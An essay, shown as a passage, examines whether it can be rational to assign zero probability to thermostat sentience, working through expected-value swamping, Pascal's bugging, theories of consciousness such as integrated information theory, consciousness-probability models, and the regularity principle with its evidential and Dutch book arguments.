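# Whether it can be rational to give zero probability to thermostat sentience

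## Why does it matter whether the probability is tiny or zero?

Thermostat sentience is the hypothesis that a thermostat, or some device about as simple, has experiences that feel good or bad to it. Few people believe it, but philosophers have reason to discuss it because some theories of consciousness allow it and such devices are extremely numerous. Even a very small probability of sentience, multiplied by the number of devices, can outweigh the interests of all humans in a moral calculation. If the probability is zero, the product is also zero, however many devices there are. Whether a rational person may assign zero here is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. One much-debated principle in that field, the regularity principle, forbids assigning zero to anything possible.

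### The devices and what they might feel

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and switches a heater on or off accordingly. A computer's processor can do more, but each step is simple. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. Both are simple devices, meaning they have little internal organisation compared with a brain.

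Dan Lloyd had proposed a small connectionist network, a set of simple linked units, as a model of conscious experience. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, the philosopher David Chalmers replied that it seemed arbitrary to stop there, since a thermostat also takes an input, quickly transforms it and produces an output, with fewer parts. He chose the thermostat for its simplicity, which also makes it a suitable case for asking whether zero probability can be rational. If a rational person may be certain that some working mechanism feels nothing, a thermostat should qualify, since it has no nervous system, no kinship with animals and no behaviour beyond working a switch.

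Consciousness means having any subjective experience at all, while sentience, in the sense that matters for ethics, means having experiences that feel good or bad. Birch explains in *The Concept of Sentience* (2024) why something could be conscious without being sentient. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets had a raw feeling without any content, something like static on a television screen. An animal with only that feeling would be conscious, but it would not be sentient unless the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant.

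The probability that a thermostat is sentient is the probability that it is conscious multiplied by the probability that, if it is conscious, its experience feels good or bad. Someone who puts each of these at one in a thousand gets one in a million. Even someone convinced that thermostats are conscious could doubt that their experience ever feels good or bad.

Thermostat sentience matters ethically because it bears on moral standing. Jeff Sebo, in *Moral Circle Explosion*, describes a being with moral standing as one that matters for its own sake. Any duty not to slash a painting is for the sake of those who care about the painting, whereas the duty not to injure a person is for that person's own sake. Many philosophers now accept that sentience is enough for moral standing. On that view, a sentient thermostat would have a claim on us, however slight.

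### Credences, evidence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A rational person's credences over a full set of rival possibilities add up to 1.

The standard rule for updating on evidence is conditionalisation, which sets the new credence in a claim equal to the old credence in it given the evidence. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, traces the rule to the idea that learning should reflect past suppositions. If I thought a claim likely supposing that some event occurred, I should think it likely once I learn that the event occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into two steps. The first reduces the credence in every possibility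 that the evidence excludes to zero, and the second multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1.

Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.5 that the butler did it, 0.3 that the cook did and 0.2 that the gardener did, and then learns that the butler was abroad. Her credence in the butler's guilt drops to 0 and the other two double, to 0.6 and 0.4. The cook is still one and a half times as likely as the gardener to be guilty, because the butler's alibi isn't evidence about which of the other two did it.

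Whether the probability is tiny or zero matters greatly for learning from evidence, even though the difference rarely shows in everyday life. Someone who gives thermostat sentience zero probability and updates by conditionalisation can never raise that probability, whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. If they start at one in a million instead, evidence that is a million times more likely if thermostats are sentient than if they are not will raise the probability to about one half.

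The difference matters just as much for someone deciding what to do. According to the prevailing theory of rational choice, a person should pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 units whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella. The method is close to common sense when the values are this modest, and it becomes contentious only when a probability near zero is multiplied by an enormous value.

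### The swamping sum

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10^15 (a million billion) simple devices, and that each, if sentient, has one ten-thousandth of the moral weight of a human. If they are all sentient, their combined moral weight equals that of 10^11 humans, about twelve times the world's present population. Their expected moral weight is that total multiplied by the credence that they are sentient.

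| Credence in sentience | Expected weight of 10^15 devices | Expected weight of 10^21 devices |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (10^-6) | 100,000 humans | 100 billion humans |
| One in a trillion (10^-12) | 0.1 of a human | 100,000 humans |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

At a credence of one in a million, the devices carry as much weight as 100,000 people. At one in a trillion, they carry a tenth of the weight of one person. A low enough credence solves the problem only for a given number of devices. With a million times as many, a credence of one in a trillion also gives them the weight of 100,000 people.

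Let p be the credence that the devices are sentient, w the weight of each device if it is sentient, and N the number of devices. The expected weight is then p × w × N, which exceeds any given amount M once N is greater than M / (p × w). With p at one in a trillion and w at one ten-thousandth, 10^16 devices match one human being and about 8 × 10^25 match everyone now alive. Every positive p has a finite threshold of this kind, but if p is zero, the expected weight stays at zero however many devices there are. When p is positive, a small probability multiplied by a vast number of possible subjects can come to dominate the calculation, which is usually called swamping.

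An expected weight of 100,000 humans is easy to mistake for a likely total. Thermostats are much alike, so probably either all of them are sentient or none are. A person with a credence of one in a million then thinks the total weight is almost certainly zero, with a one-in-a-million chance that it is 10^11 human equivalents. If each of the 10^15 devices instead had its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, about a billion of them would almost certainly be sentient, and their total weight would be close to 100,000 humans. The expected value is the same in both cases, but the objection to letting remote possibilities dominate our moral decisions applies to the all-or-nothing case, which is probably the one thermostats fall under.

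Writers on animal ethics have published calculations of this form for insects. Brian Tomasik's essay *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience*, on the website Reducing Suffering, starts from a 40 per cent probability that insects are sentient and a 50 per cent chance that, if they are, he would give each at least a tenth of a human's weight. Multiplying these gives 0.02 human equivalents per insect, or around 10^16 for some 10^18 insects, compared with roughly 10^10 humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, use 10^19 insects, each with a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. They calculate that even if insects have only a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, a panel with seats in proportion to expected sentience would have about a hundred representatives of insects for every one of humans. Critics can dispute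 the weights or the biology, but they can hardly call a probability of 10 or 40 per cent negligible.

### Pascal's bugging

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, considers much lower probabilities. He thinks the real test is a being, such as a microbe, that has perhaps a one in a hundred million chance of sentience, or less, but exists in astronomical numbers. He works within classical utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain in total, but he thinks any theory with a duty to help others or to avoid harming them will face a version of the problem.

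He calls the problem Pascal's bugging, after a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. Anyone whose credence in the promise is below one half should refuse. The stranger then keeps raising the offer. Each new promise is harder to believe, but if the prize grows faster than the credence shrinks, expected value eventually favours handing over the money. For a promised $10 million, a credence just above one in a million is enough.

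In Sebo's example, the chance that microbes are sentient is astronomically low, and each would have astronomically little welfare if it were sentient. With enough microbes, a utilitarian who maximises expected value must still put them first, other things being equal. The same calculation applies to a plan with a minute chance of creating a vast number of happy people in the distant future, except that the improbable part is the people's existence rather than their sentience.

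Pascal's bugging is harder to dismiss than Pascal's mugging. The mugger's victim can doubt larger promises more, so that their credence falls at least as fast as the prize grows and the product of the two stays small. This response doesn't work for microbes or thermostats. Whether a thermostat feels anything doesn't depend on how many thermostats exist, so a person has no reason to lower their credence as the number rises.

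Sebo considers the reply that the probability is simply zero. He accepts that this would solve the problem but thinks it would be rash, because people can directly observe only their own minds and theories of consciousness disagree widely about which other minds exist. Panpsychism, for example, holds that consciousness is everywhere, including in microbes. Sebo prefers the reply that the expected welfare of microbes, though above zero, may be too low to outweigh that of other populations. As the table shows, this reply holds only up to some number of microbes. His argument against zero also lacks a premise. It shows that nobody can directly observe whether microbes are conscious, but it would need a further claim about what rationality demands to show that a credence of zero is irrational. A person may take the problem of other minds seriously without accepting such a claim.

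Sebo's other replies are practical. If people don't know what is good for microbes and can't bring it about, they can leave microbes out of their plans, whatever the expected weight. The same holds for thermostats, since an expected weight can't guide action until someone knows which actions would make the devices feel better or worse. But Sebo adds that having very little knowledge is different from having none, and may only add another step to the calculation. He also suggests that keeping humanity going may be the best way to serve small beings in the long run. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this makes the priority of humans contingent and temporary. They also find it unclear why Sebo can permissibly neglect the microbes in his own body, as he says elsewhere.

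### Changing the credence or changing the rule

Someone who wants to resist swamping can change either their credence or the way credences guide action. The first option is to assign thermostat sentience a probability of zero and leave the theory of expected value as it was. That assignment is a claim about thermostats, so others can ask what supports it. If the person updates by conditionalisation, no later evidence can raise the probability above zero.

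Someone can keep a small credence in thermostat sentience but change the rule for how it affects decisions. The prevailing rule is to maximize expected utility, and it faces serious challenges, including infinite or unbounded value and aversion to risk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). That leaves room for alternatives, such as a discounting rule that ignores outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. The drawback is that this rule would also ignore an equally small chance that a dam will burst or a reactor fail.

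Sebo mentions that one could also avoid the problem by giving up the utilitarian idea that welfare adds up across individuals without limit. That would change what counts as good, but it would not settle what to believe about thermostats.

Three grounds might justify setting thermostats aside without a discounting rule. The boldest is certainty, the view that a rational person may rule out thermostat sentience and give it a credence of zero. A more modest ground is credence rounding, in which the person replaces a very small credence with zero because finer distinctions are beyond their abilities or the evidence. The third is practical certainty, in which the person keeps a positive credence and admits that thermostats could be sentient, but treats the matter as settled when deciding what to do.

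## Why would anyone give a thermostat any chance of sentience?

The reasons to take thermostat sentience seriously come from theories of consciousness. Permissive theories imply that some simple devices are conscious. Anyone who gives such a theory a little credence must also give some to thermostat sentience, unless they are sure that the theory excludes thermostats or that a conscious thermostat would feel nothing good or bad.

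### Chalmers's argument

In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers points out that a thermostat meets two conditions Lloyd set for systems like NETtalk, a small network that turns written English into speech sounds. Lloyd wanted such a system to be interpretable as a model of the world, and he wanted its distinctions to match distinctions in our world. A thermostat represents temperature and separates hot from cold. Unlike a thermostat, NETtalk holds many pieces of information at once, spread over the same units, and Lloyd saw in this layering something of the richness of human experience. Chalmers doubts that experience has to be rich. He imagines a damaged creature that can now distinguish only hot from cold, which would still have experience, though of a very poor kind.

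Chalmers then looks for another requirement that would include animals and exclude thermostats. Requiring the ability to report experiences would exclude dogs and cats. Requiring the ability to think about experiences also seems too strict, since people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about them, and a dog might see without a concept of seeing. Complexity is a popular answer, but Chalmers thinks it only postpones the question. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it, and someone who says that consciousness requires complexity should likewise be able to say what the complexity is for.

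To Chalmers, the essential features of human colour vision seem to be that it makes certain discriminations and makes the results available for controlling behaviour. Mice and flies do this too, and so does a thermostat, with one discrimination and one switch. *The Conscious Mind* (1996) turns this argument into a challenge to say where experience stops as a conscious system is simplified a little at a time.

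The two ends of a series can differ even if it has no obvious stopping point. Three grains of sand are not a heap, even though nobody can say which added grain would make them one. Chalmers concludes only that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. He also suspects that something has gone wrong in Lloyd's project, because no model of processing, however complex, explains why there is any experience at all. His argument mainly shows that we don't know which property, if any, makes the difference between a fly and a thermostat. That ignorance is a reason for some doubt about whether thermostats lack sentience, but we can't infer from it how large that doubt should be.

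### Integrated information in very simple circuits

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a positive reason to think that some simple devices are conscious. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch 2015) presents it as a theory of what experience is and which physical systems can have it. Roughly, a system integrates information to the extent that its present state, taken as a whole, carries information about its past and future states that its separate parts do not carry. Phi is the theory's measure of this integration. *An information integration theory of consciousness* equates experience with the capacity to integrate information, so most natural and artificial systems should have some degree of experience.

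A photodiode, a light sensor that is either on or off, is about as simple as a thermostat. According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), IIT makes it minimally conscious because its phi is above zero. But this result depends on how the photodiode is wired. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out a later version of the theory, describes a photodiode in which a detector drives an output and the output does not affect the detector. In that theory, the pair has no experience, and neither does any other system that passes signals in only one direction, however complicated it is.

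A thermostat's sensor drives its switch, and in a basic model the switch affects the sensor only through the heater and the air in the room. The device alone therefore resembles the photodiode without feedback, but it forms a loop together with the heater and the room. Under IIT's rule for choosing the system's boundary, a region of matter is conscious only if it integrates more information than every other region that overlaps with it.

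Nobody can yet apply that rule to a real thermostat. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. For many ways of dividing a real physical system into parts, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and phi then has no definite value. Researchers have computed phi only for toy systems of on-off units that update in discrete steps.

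Barrett and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if IIT is true, conscious regions fill space and time without gaps, and every piece of matter belongs to exactly one of them at any moment. Almost all of these regions would have almost no conscious content. The matter in a thermostat would then always be part of a conscious region, but that region could be a speck inside the casing or larger than the device. This complicates the swamping sum, because the number of conscious subjects could differ from the number of thermostats.

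### Tomasik and Muehlhauser on the edges of a concept

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Brian Tomasik (2014) also concludes that consciousness is everywhere, but without using a formula. He argues that if someone described every physical event in your brain to a stranger, without using words such as "feeling", the stranger would probably take you for an automaton. The stranger would be wrong, so Tomasik thinks we should distrust the same reaction when we have it to an insect. In his view, consciousness is what the brain computes, seen from the inside. He defines a computation as any lawlike change from input conditions to output conditions, so every physical process counts. He also sees no sharp cut-off among computations, because information that the brain broadcasts widely, and can therefore report, differs only by degree from information that it broadcasts locally.

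Tomasik also argues that every object fits the concept of consciousness a little. The things we call conscious form a cluster, and any object, however unlike them, is only a finite distance from the cluster's centre. He argues similarly that even rocks fit the concept of life a little, because they have regular structure, change size with age and break into smaller rocks. *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*, Open Philanthropy's notes of his discussion with the research analyst Luke Muehlhauser, gives an illustration in which a human might fit "conscious" to 99 per cent and an electron to about 0.01 per cent.

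Muehlhauser shares many of Tomasik's premises. Both are physicalists, who think that consciousness consists entirely of physical processes, and functionalists, who think that whether a system is conscious depends on what it does rather than what it is made of. Neither expects a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems. But Muehlhauser thinks that a system isn't conscious at all unless certain features interact in the right way. He describes Tomasik's position as a special case of "pan-everythingism about everything". "Furniture" has fuzzy borders too, he says, but an electron still isn't furniture to some tiny degree. Similarly, someone who loves brutalist architecture has no reason to feel a slight affection for sea slugs just because a sea slug is only finitely far from a brutalist building in the space of concepts.

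Tomasik grants that ordinary speech works as Muehlhauser describes, but he thinks marginal cases become important for an agent that tries to maximise something. An agent trying to maximise tables would have to decide whether an electron counts as a table to some tiny degree, because the universe contains around 10^80 electrons and few tables.

This reply assumes something Muehlhauser denies, that a person who values tables must also value other things in proportion to how much they resemble tables. Someone who wants to prevent pain can decline to care about things that are only a little like pain. Tomasik's account allows this. He calls the attribution of consciousness "a kind of poetry" and recommends setting a thing's degree of consciousness by how much moral concern we feel for it. If that is right, the disagreement is mostly about what to care about, and no measurement of a thermostat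 would settle it. According to the conversation notes, there may be no experiment that could decide between the two views.

### A degree of zero and a credence of zero

Muehlhauser's claim that an electron has no consciousness whatever is about its degree of consciousness, and leaves open how confident he is. Someone could be 99 per cent sure that a thermostat has no consciousness, and so give a 1 per cent probability to its having some. Someone who is certain that Tomasik is right gives a 100 per cent probability to the thermostat being conscious to some degree, even if they put that degree at 0.01 per cent.

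In a calculation of expected weight, a low degree of consciousness reduces the weight of each device, while doubt about whether it is conscious at all reduces the probability. Treating Tomasik's 0.01 per cent as a probability would turn his confident claim about faint consciousness into a doubtful claim about consciousness of ordinary strength. It would also make Muehlhauser look certain of something he may only believe.

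### Theories that exclude thermostats

Biological theories exclude thermostats because they aren't made of the right material or aren't alive. John Searle argued that consciousness depends on the causal powers of living tissue, just as digestion depends on real acids and enzymes, which a computer simulation of a stomach lacks. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, group his view with several others that require a particular kind of material, including Ned Block's "meat hypothesis", on which the electrochemical signalling of neurons may be necessary. Block observes that plausible candidates for consciousness have evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems, but not from those with purely electrical ones. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, holds that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. A thermostat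 regulates a room's temperature, but it has no metabolism and doesn't need the room to be warm to keep existing.

Higher-order theories exclude thermostats for a different reason. On these theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A thermostat has a state that tracks the temperature but no state that tracks that first state. The requirement is so demanding that some defenders of these theories deny consciousness to most non-human animals, as *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) notes. People who are confident that dogs see and feel doubt the theories for this reason. Chalmers thinks the theories describe reflective consciousness, which includes awareness of one's own experience, and leave simpler experience unexplained.

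The evidence for biological theories is also incomplete, because every system we confidently call conscious is alive, has neurons and has a good deal of internal organisation, and we can't tell from these clear cases which of those features matters. Block's comparison helps to separate electrical from electrochemical signalling, but it relies on a prior judgement about which animals are plausible candidates for consciousness. It is reasonable to think that some theory that excludes thermostats is much more likely to be true than any permissive one, but someone who is 95 per cent confident that some such theory is true still has 5 per cent left for the alternatives.

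### The mixture sum

That remainder puts a lower limit on the credence in thermostat sentience. Someone who is unsure which theory is true should work out the probability of sentience on each theory, multiply it by their credence in that theory, and add up the results:

P(sentient) = sum over all theories T of P(T) × P(conscious, given T) × P(feels good or bad, given conscious and T)

This is the law of total probability, with one term for each theory. Chandaria and colleagues combine rival views about consciousness in the same way, weighting the probability that a system is conscious on each view by the credence in that view. No term can be negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. The credence in sentience is therefore at least the product of the credence in one permissive theory, the chance that a thermostat is conscious on that theory, and the chance that its experience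 would feel good or bad.

Take a person with a credence of 0.01 in a permissive theory. They think it an even bet that a thermostat would be conscious if the theory were true, perhaps because they can't tell whether its wiring has the right kind of feedback. They give a 0.01 chance that a conscious thermostat's experience would feel good or bad. Then

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. If every other theory they consider excludes thermostats, this is their whole credence, and otherwise it is higher. In the earlier example of a million billion devices, it gives them the expected weight of five million people.

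These inputs are illustrative, and a sceptic can lower them. But to bring the product down to one in a trillion, the sceptic would have to set all three at one in ten thousand, or offset a higher figure for one with an even lower figure for another. Few people who have read the arguments for IIT would say they are 99.99 per cent sure that it and every theory like it are false.

The chance that the experience feels good or bad is the least certain of the three numbers, and it could be zero even if the other two are not. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how IIT could account for the capacity to suffer. They also discuss a large grid of inactive logic gates, which has a very high phi. According to IIT, the grid would experience an empty space, without even a sense of time. Nothing in that experience seems pleasant or unpleasant. If a thermostat's experience were similarly bare, the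 term for IIT would be zero.

Tomasik lists processes that probably occur in pain, including classifying a stimulus as bad, learning to avoid it, attending to its source, storing a memory of it and trying to escape even when that interferes with other goals. A basic thermostat reacts when the temperature departs from its setting but does none of the rest.

However, a person who accepts, for the sake of argument, that one discrimination and one switch are enough for consciousness has already given up most of the usual demands for complicated machinery. It would be odd for them to insist on such machinery for good and bad feeling without a separate reason. A thermostat has something like a target, and correcting departures from it is at least a crude analogue of aversion. The sum should therefore use the chance of good or bad feeling given that the permissive theory is true, which may be higher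 than the figure that first comes to mind.

### What the models say about very simple systems

Shiller and colleagues have tried to estimate the probability that a system is conscious by drawing on many theories at once. Their Digital Consciousness Model starts from 206 indicators, such as whether the system is carbon-based or keeps a representation of itself. These are evidence about whether the system has 20 broader features, including attention and self-modelling, which are in turn evidence about whether it is conscious. How strongly a feature counts depends on how much more common it is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones, and on how rare it is in unconscious ones.

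The model sets these strengths separately for 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories such as IIT to the informal idea that a conscious system seems like a person when you talk to it. It then averages the 13 results, weighting each stance by how plausible a panel of 13 consciousness experts found it.

The simplest system in the study is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and answered from fixed scripts. Its estimated probability of consciousness is 0.006, compared with 0.08 for large language models of 2024, 0.49 for chickens and 0.85 for humans. ELIZA's probability is no higher than 0.03 under any stance. The researchers filled in ELIZA's indicators themselves because they thought the answers were uncontroversial.

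All these figures depend heavily on the prior probability, which is the credence before considering any of the indicators. Shiller and colleagues gave every system a prior of one in six, partly because it spreads the results out enough to make them easy to compare. They don't endorse the final probabilities. They have more confidence in the ranking of the systems and in whether the evidence raises or lowers each system's probability, both of which hardly changed when they tried other priors.

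The fall in ELIZA's probability of consciousness from one in six to 0.006 means that the evidence multiplied the odds by about 0.03. (Their table lists 0.05, which would give a final probability of about 0.01.) A factor of 0.03 would reduce a prior of one half to about 3 per cent, and a prior of one in a million to about three in a hundred million. The evidence against ELIZA is strong on any of these priors, but whether the final probability is small enough to ignore depends mostly on the prior.

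The 0.006 figure also does not show that a rational credence must be positive. Every indicator in the model shifts the odds by a finite factor, so a positive prior can never end at zero. The average does not cover every permissive theory, since the 13 stances include IIT but not panpsychism, which the researchers name as a possible addition. The model also estimates only consciousness, so a figure for sentience would have to be lower unless every conscious system is sentient.

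Chandaria and colleagues score a thermostat using a model with 37 indicators across five levels of description, from outward behaviour to a creature's interaction with its environment. They grant the thermostat two indicators, scaling its responses appropriately and regulating something, and call this charitable. The result is 0.000 whether they put most of their credence in the behavioural and computational levels or in the biological and environmental ones.

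They chose the thermostat to check the model against an obvious negative case, so its low score shows that the model behaves as they expected and gives little independent evidence about thermostats. The indicators also suit rich minds better than faint ones. At the level where they place IIT, the list includes a self-model and metacognition (monitoring one's own mental processes), but a photodiode needs neither to have a phi above zero.

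The score is also rounded. At three decimal places, any probability below 0.0005 appears as 0.000, including the one in 20,000 from the mixture sum. Chandaria and colleagues treat no indicator as strictly necessary for consciousness, so missing 35 of them makes the probability very small but not zero.

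## What do the regularity principle and Cromwell's rule demand, and why accept them?

Someone who gives zero credence to every permissive theory can do the mixture sum correctly and get zero for thermostat sentience. The axioms of probability allow this, but if the regularity principle or Cromwell's rule is right, it was a mistake to give those theories zero credence.

### Two principles and their origins

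The regularity principle is the claim that a rational person gives credence zero only to what is impossible. Writing C(X) for the person's credence in X:

If X is possible, then C(X) > 0

The axioms already require C(X) to be at least zero. Hájek points out in *Staying Regular?* that regularity only strengthens this to "more than zero" for possible claims. Because the credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, regularity also forbids a credence of 1 in anything that could be false. Authors disagree about which kind of possibility the principle needs, and the answer matters for thermostats.

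The principle grew out of work on betting in the 1950s. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* opens with the complaint that Rudolf Carnap and others had borrowed the axioms for degrees of confirmation from the theory of frequencies without justifying them. In 1955, Kemeny and Abner Shimony both looked for a justification in the idea of a fair bet. They wanted a person's betting rates to rule out any weak Dutch book, a set of bets that can lose money but cannot win any. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) records that Shimony called this condition coherence and Kemeny called it strict fairness. It is now known by Carnap's name, strict coherence.

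Shimony argued that strict coherence requires regularity, Kemeny argued that regularity is enough for strict coherence, and Carnap concluded that the two are equivalent. In *Strict coherence on many-valued events*, Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna (2018) proved a similar equivalence for claims that can be true to a degree. That equivalence would apply even if "this thermostat is conscious" were very slightly true, as Tomasik believes.

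David Lewis (1980) applied regularity to the initial credences of an ideally rational agent, before the agent has any evidence about the world. Such an agent gives zero credence only to a proposition that is true in no possible world. One of Lewis's reasons, quoted in Easwaran's *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), is that the agent should be able to update on anything they might learn. The usual formula for updating divides by the prior credence in the evidence, so it is undefined when that credence is zero.

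Cromwell's rule is the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to avoid prior probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically false or true. He named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example is the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. He argued that it should have a small probability, even if only one in a million, because otherwise you still wouldn't believe it after an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

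Regularity is a condition on rational credences, so anyone who violates it is to that extent irrational, whereas Cromwell's rule is advice about choosing a prior, which a statistician can have good reasons to ignore. For example, someone who models a coin toss as heads or tails assigns zero probability to the coin landing on its edge, and for most purposes the model works just as well.

Regularity and Cromwell's rule can also apply at different times. The detective who learned that the butler was abroad now has a credence of zero in his guilt, although "the butler did it" is not a contradiction. If regularity covered her credences at every moment, and "possible" meant logically possible, she would be irrational. Lewis's version and Cromwell's rule apply only to the starting point, so they allow her credence of zero. This makes little difference for thermostats, because nobody has observed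 anything that rules out thermostat sentience as the alibi rules out the butler's guilt. A person who started with a positive credence and updated by conditionalisation should therefore still have one.

Neither principle sets a minimum size for the credence, so a credence of 10^-100 would satisfy both. The size hardly matters in Lindley's setting, where the small probability only needs to let strong evidence increase it. But it matters a great deal in the swamping sum, where even Lindley's one in a million would be enough for the devices to dominate.

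### The argument from evidence

In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang discusses three reasons philosophers have given for regularity. One is that a person who gives a claim zero credence can't learn that they were wrong. The other two concern evidence and betting.

The argument from evidence starts from the idea that a person's credence in a claim should reflect the strength of their evidence for it. Only incontrovertible evidence justifies a credence of 1, and evidence for a claim that could be false is never incontrovertible. So nobody should give such a claim a credence of 1, or its denial a credence of zero. Tang's example is the claim that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. People may well know this, but those who accept regularity would think it hubris to be certain of it.

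The evidence against thermostat sentience also isn't conclusive, since theories of consciousness disagree about whether sentience requires the things that a thermostat lacks. Someone who gives thermostat sentience zero credence treats that disagreement as settled. The argument needs only this premise about thermostats, not the general premise that evidence for a claim that could be false is never conclusive. Hájek lists a form of regularity that fits this case, on which a person should give positive credence to whatever their evidence does not rule out.

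A critic can accept all this about the evidence and still resist the conclusion. Evidence doesn't itself determine numerical credences, so it takes a further argument to show that any gap in the evidence, however slight, requires a positive credence. The norm that credence should not exceed its support also applies to positive credences. A credence of one in a million in thermostat sentience needs support, and it is hard to say what would support that figure over one in a trillion. The argument makes zero look overconfident without showing which number should replace it.

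### The betting argument

The betting argument extends an older one, the Dutch book argument, which aims to show that credences should obey the axioms of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and the same for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather.

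Someone with a credence of zero in thermostat sentience obeys the probability axioms, so no set of bets guarantees them a loss. But they are open to a weak Dutch book. The fair price of a bet is the stake multiplied by the credence, so a bet that pays a dollar if thermostats are sentient is worth nothing to them, and they should be willing to sell it for nothing.

| | Thermostats are not sentient | Thermostats are sentient |
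|---|---|---|
| Sell the bet for nothing | No gain or loss | Lose $1 |
| Refuse | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

Refusing is never worse than selling and in one case is better, which decision theorists call weak dominance. Raising the stake to a million dollars doesn't change the expected loss for a person with zero credence, because a million times zero is still zero. A person with a credence of one in a million would want at least a dollar for that bet.

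Having no credence at all about thermostat sentience doesn't avoid the problem. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) shows how to construct a weak Dutch book from a person's other credences. Suppose a sealed box contains either a thermostat or a brick, and someone has a credence of 0.5 that it contains a thermostat and 0.5 that it contains a thermostat that feels nothing. They will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if the first claim is true, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if the second is true. If the box contains a brick or a thermostat that feels nothing, they break even. If it contains a sentient thermostat, they lose £10. Their two equal credences imply a probability of zero that the box contains a sentient thermostat, even though they never considered that question directly.

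The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, about the older argument, that anyone can avoid losing money by refusing to bet. A more defensible reading, according to the entry, is that a Dutch book is a sign of inconsistency in how a person values things. On that reading, someone with a credence of zero makes the mistake of regarding a deal as fair when they can lose money on it but can't gain any.

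Tang finds a gap in Shimony's version of the argument. Shimony assumes that if a claim could be false, a person who is certain of it could lose a bet on it. But you might never have been born, so the claim that you exist could have been false. You can't lose a bet on that claim, because if you didn't exist, you wouldn't have placed the bet. An omniscient God couldn't lose a bet on the asteroid claim either. In these cases, a credence of 1 doesn't lead to a weak Dutch book, so strict coherence does not require regularity as Shimony understood it.

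Tang revises regularity so that you should give a claim a credence of 1 only if reasoning alone, without observation, shows that you couldn't give it that credence and be wrong. You may then be certain that you exist, and God may be certain about asteroids. The betting argument does support this version, because anyone who violates it could make the bet and lose. Tang recommends it as the best statement of the requirement but doesn't argue that rationality imposes it.

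The repair does not help someone who is certain that thermostats feel nothing. Their certainty has no effect on what thermostats feel, just as yours has no effect on where asteroids went in 400 BCE. Unless reasoning alone can show that thermostats are not sentient, they could be certain and still be wrong.

### A costless precaution

Nobody knows how to find out whether a thermostat is sentient, so nobody could ever settle a bet on it, and the seller would never have to pay. The bet is therefore a poor test of what is wrong with the seller's credence, but an ordinary choice can replace it.

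Suppose a manufacturer has two versions of its thermostat software that cost the same and heat homes equally well. If thermostats are sentient, the second version spares them something unpleasant, and the choice affects nobody else. The example doesn't require anyone to find out whether thermostats are sentient, because if they are, the choice affects their welfare either way. Let p be the manufacturer's credence in thermostat sentience and b the benefit to the thermostats if they are sentient. The expected value of the second version is higher by p × b, which is positive for any positive p, however small. If p is zero, the two versions have equal expected value, and the manufacturer has no reason on that basis to choose the second, even if it would spare a million billion devices.

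This seems worse than the bet, because the person who sells the bet risks only their own money, while the thermostats would bear any harm from the manufacturer's indifference.

Easwaran's answer to the betting argument also applies here. He agrees that a rational person regards a bet as favourable when its price is better than their credence implies, but he drops the assumption that they must regard a bet at exactly the implied price as fair. The older Dutch book argument still works without that assumption. The person with the inconsistent credences about rain could pay 59 cents for each bet, which they must regard as a bargain, and would still lose 18 cents for certain. The argument against zero depends on that assumption, because if the buyer pays even a cent for the thermostat bet, the seller can gain a cent, and the bets are no longer a weak Dutch book.

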